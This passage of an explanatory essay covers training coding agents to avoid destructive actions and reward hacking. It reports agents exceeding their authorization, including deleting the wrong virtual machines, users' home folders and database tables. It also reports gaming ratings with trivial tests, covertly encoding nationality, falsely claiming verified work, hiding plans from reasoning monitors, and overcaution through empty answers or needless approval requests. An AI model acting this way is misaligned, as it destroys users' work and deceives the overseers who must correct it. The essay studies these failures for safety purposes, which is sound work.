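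All of this follows from the incentives alone. A real agent may generalize from either penalty in ways that the arithmetic doesn't capture.

### Training coding agents to preserve a user's work

OpenAI has trained its coding agent, Codex, to avoid one destructive action, undoing the user's edits. According to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits. During reinforcement learning, a simulated user therefore made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned a reward if it didn't undo them. This makes a rare conflict common in training. It should also make the harm easy to detect, because the developers know which edits the simulated user made.

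OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describe the same training for later models. OpenAI measures the result with a test of whether the agent preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions:

| Model | Score | Training or prompting described |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Simulated user |
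| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | Simulated user |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | Simulated user; prompt to clarify conflicting edits |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | Undoing only the agent's own changes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | Avoiding overwrites without extra cautious prompts |

The scores compare different models, so they can't isolate the effect of the simulated user. The first model trained with the simulated user scored 0.05 higher than its predecessor, but that predecessor had already gained 0.04, apparently without this training. The largest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, came when OpenAI also added the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms that earlier models had extra prompting to keep their scores high. When OpenAI retested GPT-5.5 alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and Sol scored 0.05 lower.

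A high score on this test doesn't guarantee that an agent will protect a user's work on a harder one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes long tasks in which the agent must undo its own changes while leaving the user's intact. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.12 higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on the standard test, but it preserved the user's work only 8% of the time on these tasks, compared with 18% for GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI trained for this situation, undid exactly the right changes 52% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it preserved the user's work only slightly more often (57% compared with 53%).

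A test that measures only avoidance can also reward doing nothing, since an agent that stops immediately never overwrites a file. OpenAI therefore reports how often the agent completes a difficult task without overwriting anything it shouldn't. Both GPT-5.5 and Sol scored 0.44 on this measure, so about half of the runs that avoided damage didn't complete the task correctly. This could be due to the difficulty of the tasks as much as to excessive caution.

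### The deletions of July 2026

In simulations of coding work inside OpenAI, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, although OpenAI says the absolute rate was low. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find their names where it looked, it substituted three others without asking, killed their active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of the machines might be lost.

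Training an agent not to undo a user's edits evidently didn't prevent it from choosing the wrong target here. In the database run, the agent likewise had permission to delete something but misidentified it.

After the model's release in July 2026, users reported similar losses. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot in which the agent wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared database tables. The investor Matt Shumer, who had given the agent full access to his Mac, lost almost all the files on it.

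Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, explained how an agent came to delete users' personal folders by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the most common case, users had enabled full access and turned off the sandbox, which restricts what an agent can reach. The agent tried to change the HOME variable, which normally points to the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary directory. It then mistakenly deleted the personal folder.

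Penalizing unauthorized actions may do little to prevent a slip like this, because deleting a temporary directory is usually fine. The agent needed to check which folder the command would delete. But The Decoder reports only "a handful" of such cases, and the incentive model shows why harm that rare would be hard to prevent through ordinary training. If an unchecked deletion went wrong once in 100,000 times and checking still reduced the reward by 0.03, the penalty would have to exceed 3,000 even if the rater noticed every case. It is more practical to include the trap deliberately in training tasks and to limit what the agent can delete. OpenAI's immediate response was to steer users toward safer permission settings and add safeguards.

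### Fewer harmful actions in later models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a much larger improvement. OpenAI trained this model to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to ask the user for approval. It also penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in training tasks. The tests took place in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, and every task had a safe way to finish.

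| Model | Any unintended outcome | Unauthorized transactions | Data leaks | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 38.0% | 14.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 8.0% | 7.4% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no confirmation policy | 3.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with policy | 3.0% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

Written instructions alone eliminated Sol's destructive actions in this test and cut its overall rate by more than half. They made much less difference to Astra, which was already careful. The table contains no figures for completed tasks, so it doesn't show whether Astra's caution made it less useful.

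The improvement also extended to an unfamiliar situation. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding test system. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI hadn't built training tasks around this trap, so Astra must have learned to avoid it from something more general. The penalties for cheating are a plausible cause, but OpenAI also changed the pretraining data and other parts of the training, and these tests can't separate the effects.

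Anthropic's models provide some evidence that harm and excessive refusal can decrease at the same time. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and refused substantially fewer requests without good reason. This is possible when a model gets better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. In the incentive model, that improvement means checks take less effort or are more selective. However, Anthropic says that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively in pursuit of a user's goals.

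### Approving steps without rewarding their results

The system cards compare models that differ in many ways. A controlled experiment by a Google DeepMind team changes only how far training passes rewards back. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study agents that use an early step to make a later rating easier to earn. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize its own reward plus all expected later rewards:

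$$r_t + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t} r_j\Bigr],$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, drops the second term. It replaces it with an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task:

$$r_t^{I} + r_t^{A}.$$

Here $r_t^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r_t^{A}$ is the approval. The overseer may think ahead but must not base the approval on what actually happens after the action. MONA therefore applies the earlier argument that an agent has no reason to tamper with later ratings if it isn't rewarded for them.

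In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. With MONA it earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both versions received the same ratings for each step, so rating steps was not enough to prevent the trick. The difference was whether the first step got credit for the rewards of the second. (The researchers had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer so that there was room for improvement, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.)

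A second experiment used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA version was unaffected and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

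The source of the approval mattered. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the task after each summary and used the result as the approval. The encoding came back, because summaries with hidden clues led the copy to better decisions. Step labels derived from restarts would leave the same incentive in place.

By design, an agent trained with MONA earns less measured reward than one trained on all later results, and it won't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players. They don't recommend MONA for current systems and suggest better monitoring first. They aim to prepare for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

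For the database agent, the main drawback of MONA would be that it depends on the rater at step 3. If the rater approves the connection without comparing the address with the configuration file, the later loss of the table does not correct that approval. A lenient judge would therefore be a poor choice of rater. MONA fits best where raters can judge an action when it is taken but might miss a trick spread over several steps.

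### Pleasing the rater, stopping early and hiding mistakes

MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the rating of its current step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written code that hard-coded the expected answer for each test. Asking the agent to explain its action before approval can help an honest rater, but Farquhar and colleagues note that it also makes this kind of one-step cheating more likely. The database agent could write a persuasive reason for connecting to production, and a rater who doesn't check the address might accept it.

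Agents can also avoid bad ratings by doing less. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a mathematics model learned to give empty answers. Agents can also avoid bad ratings by asking for approval, and OpenAI counts needless requests for permission as a form of task avoidance. A developer who rewards caution therefore also has to measure how often the agent finishes tasks that are safe to finish.

Hiding a mistake is more worrying because it also makes the agent harder to correct. OpenAI describes a case in which Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, even though, according to its own reasoning, this was untrue. A rater who reads only the final report would reward such a statement, as well as the false report at step 10 of the database run.

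Reading the agent's reasoning helps, but using that reasoning as a training signal may change what the agent writes. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalizing a coding model for writing down plans to cheat could lead it to keep cheating without stating its plans. In the loan experiment, a monitor penalized any mention of nationality and the model learned to encode it, but the penalty did not cause the hiding. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the sign of the penalty by accident, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still encoded it without mentioning it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so the reward for accurate decisions was enough to make it encode nationality covertly.

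OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. OpenAI hasn't established that penalties during training caused this. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior, but those flags are based on the model's reasoning, so some of the decline could come from reasoning that reveals less. The workplace tests are better evidence that Astra's behavior improved, since they count outcomes such as unauthorized purchases and deleted data.

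Developers can likewise base penalties on outcomes that a program checks, which the agent can't avoid by leaving its plan out of its reasoning.
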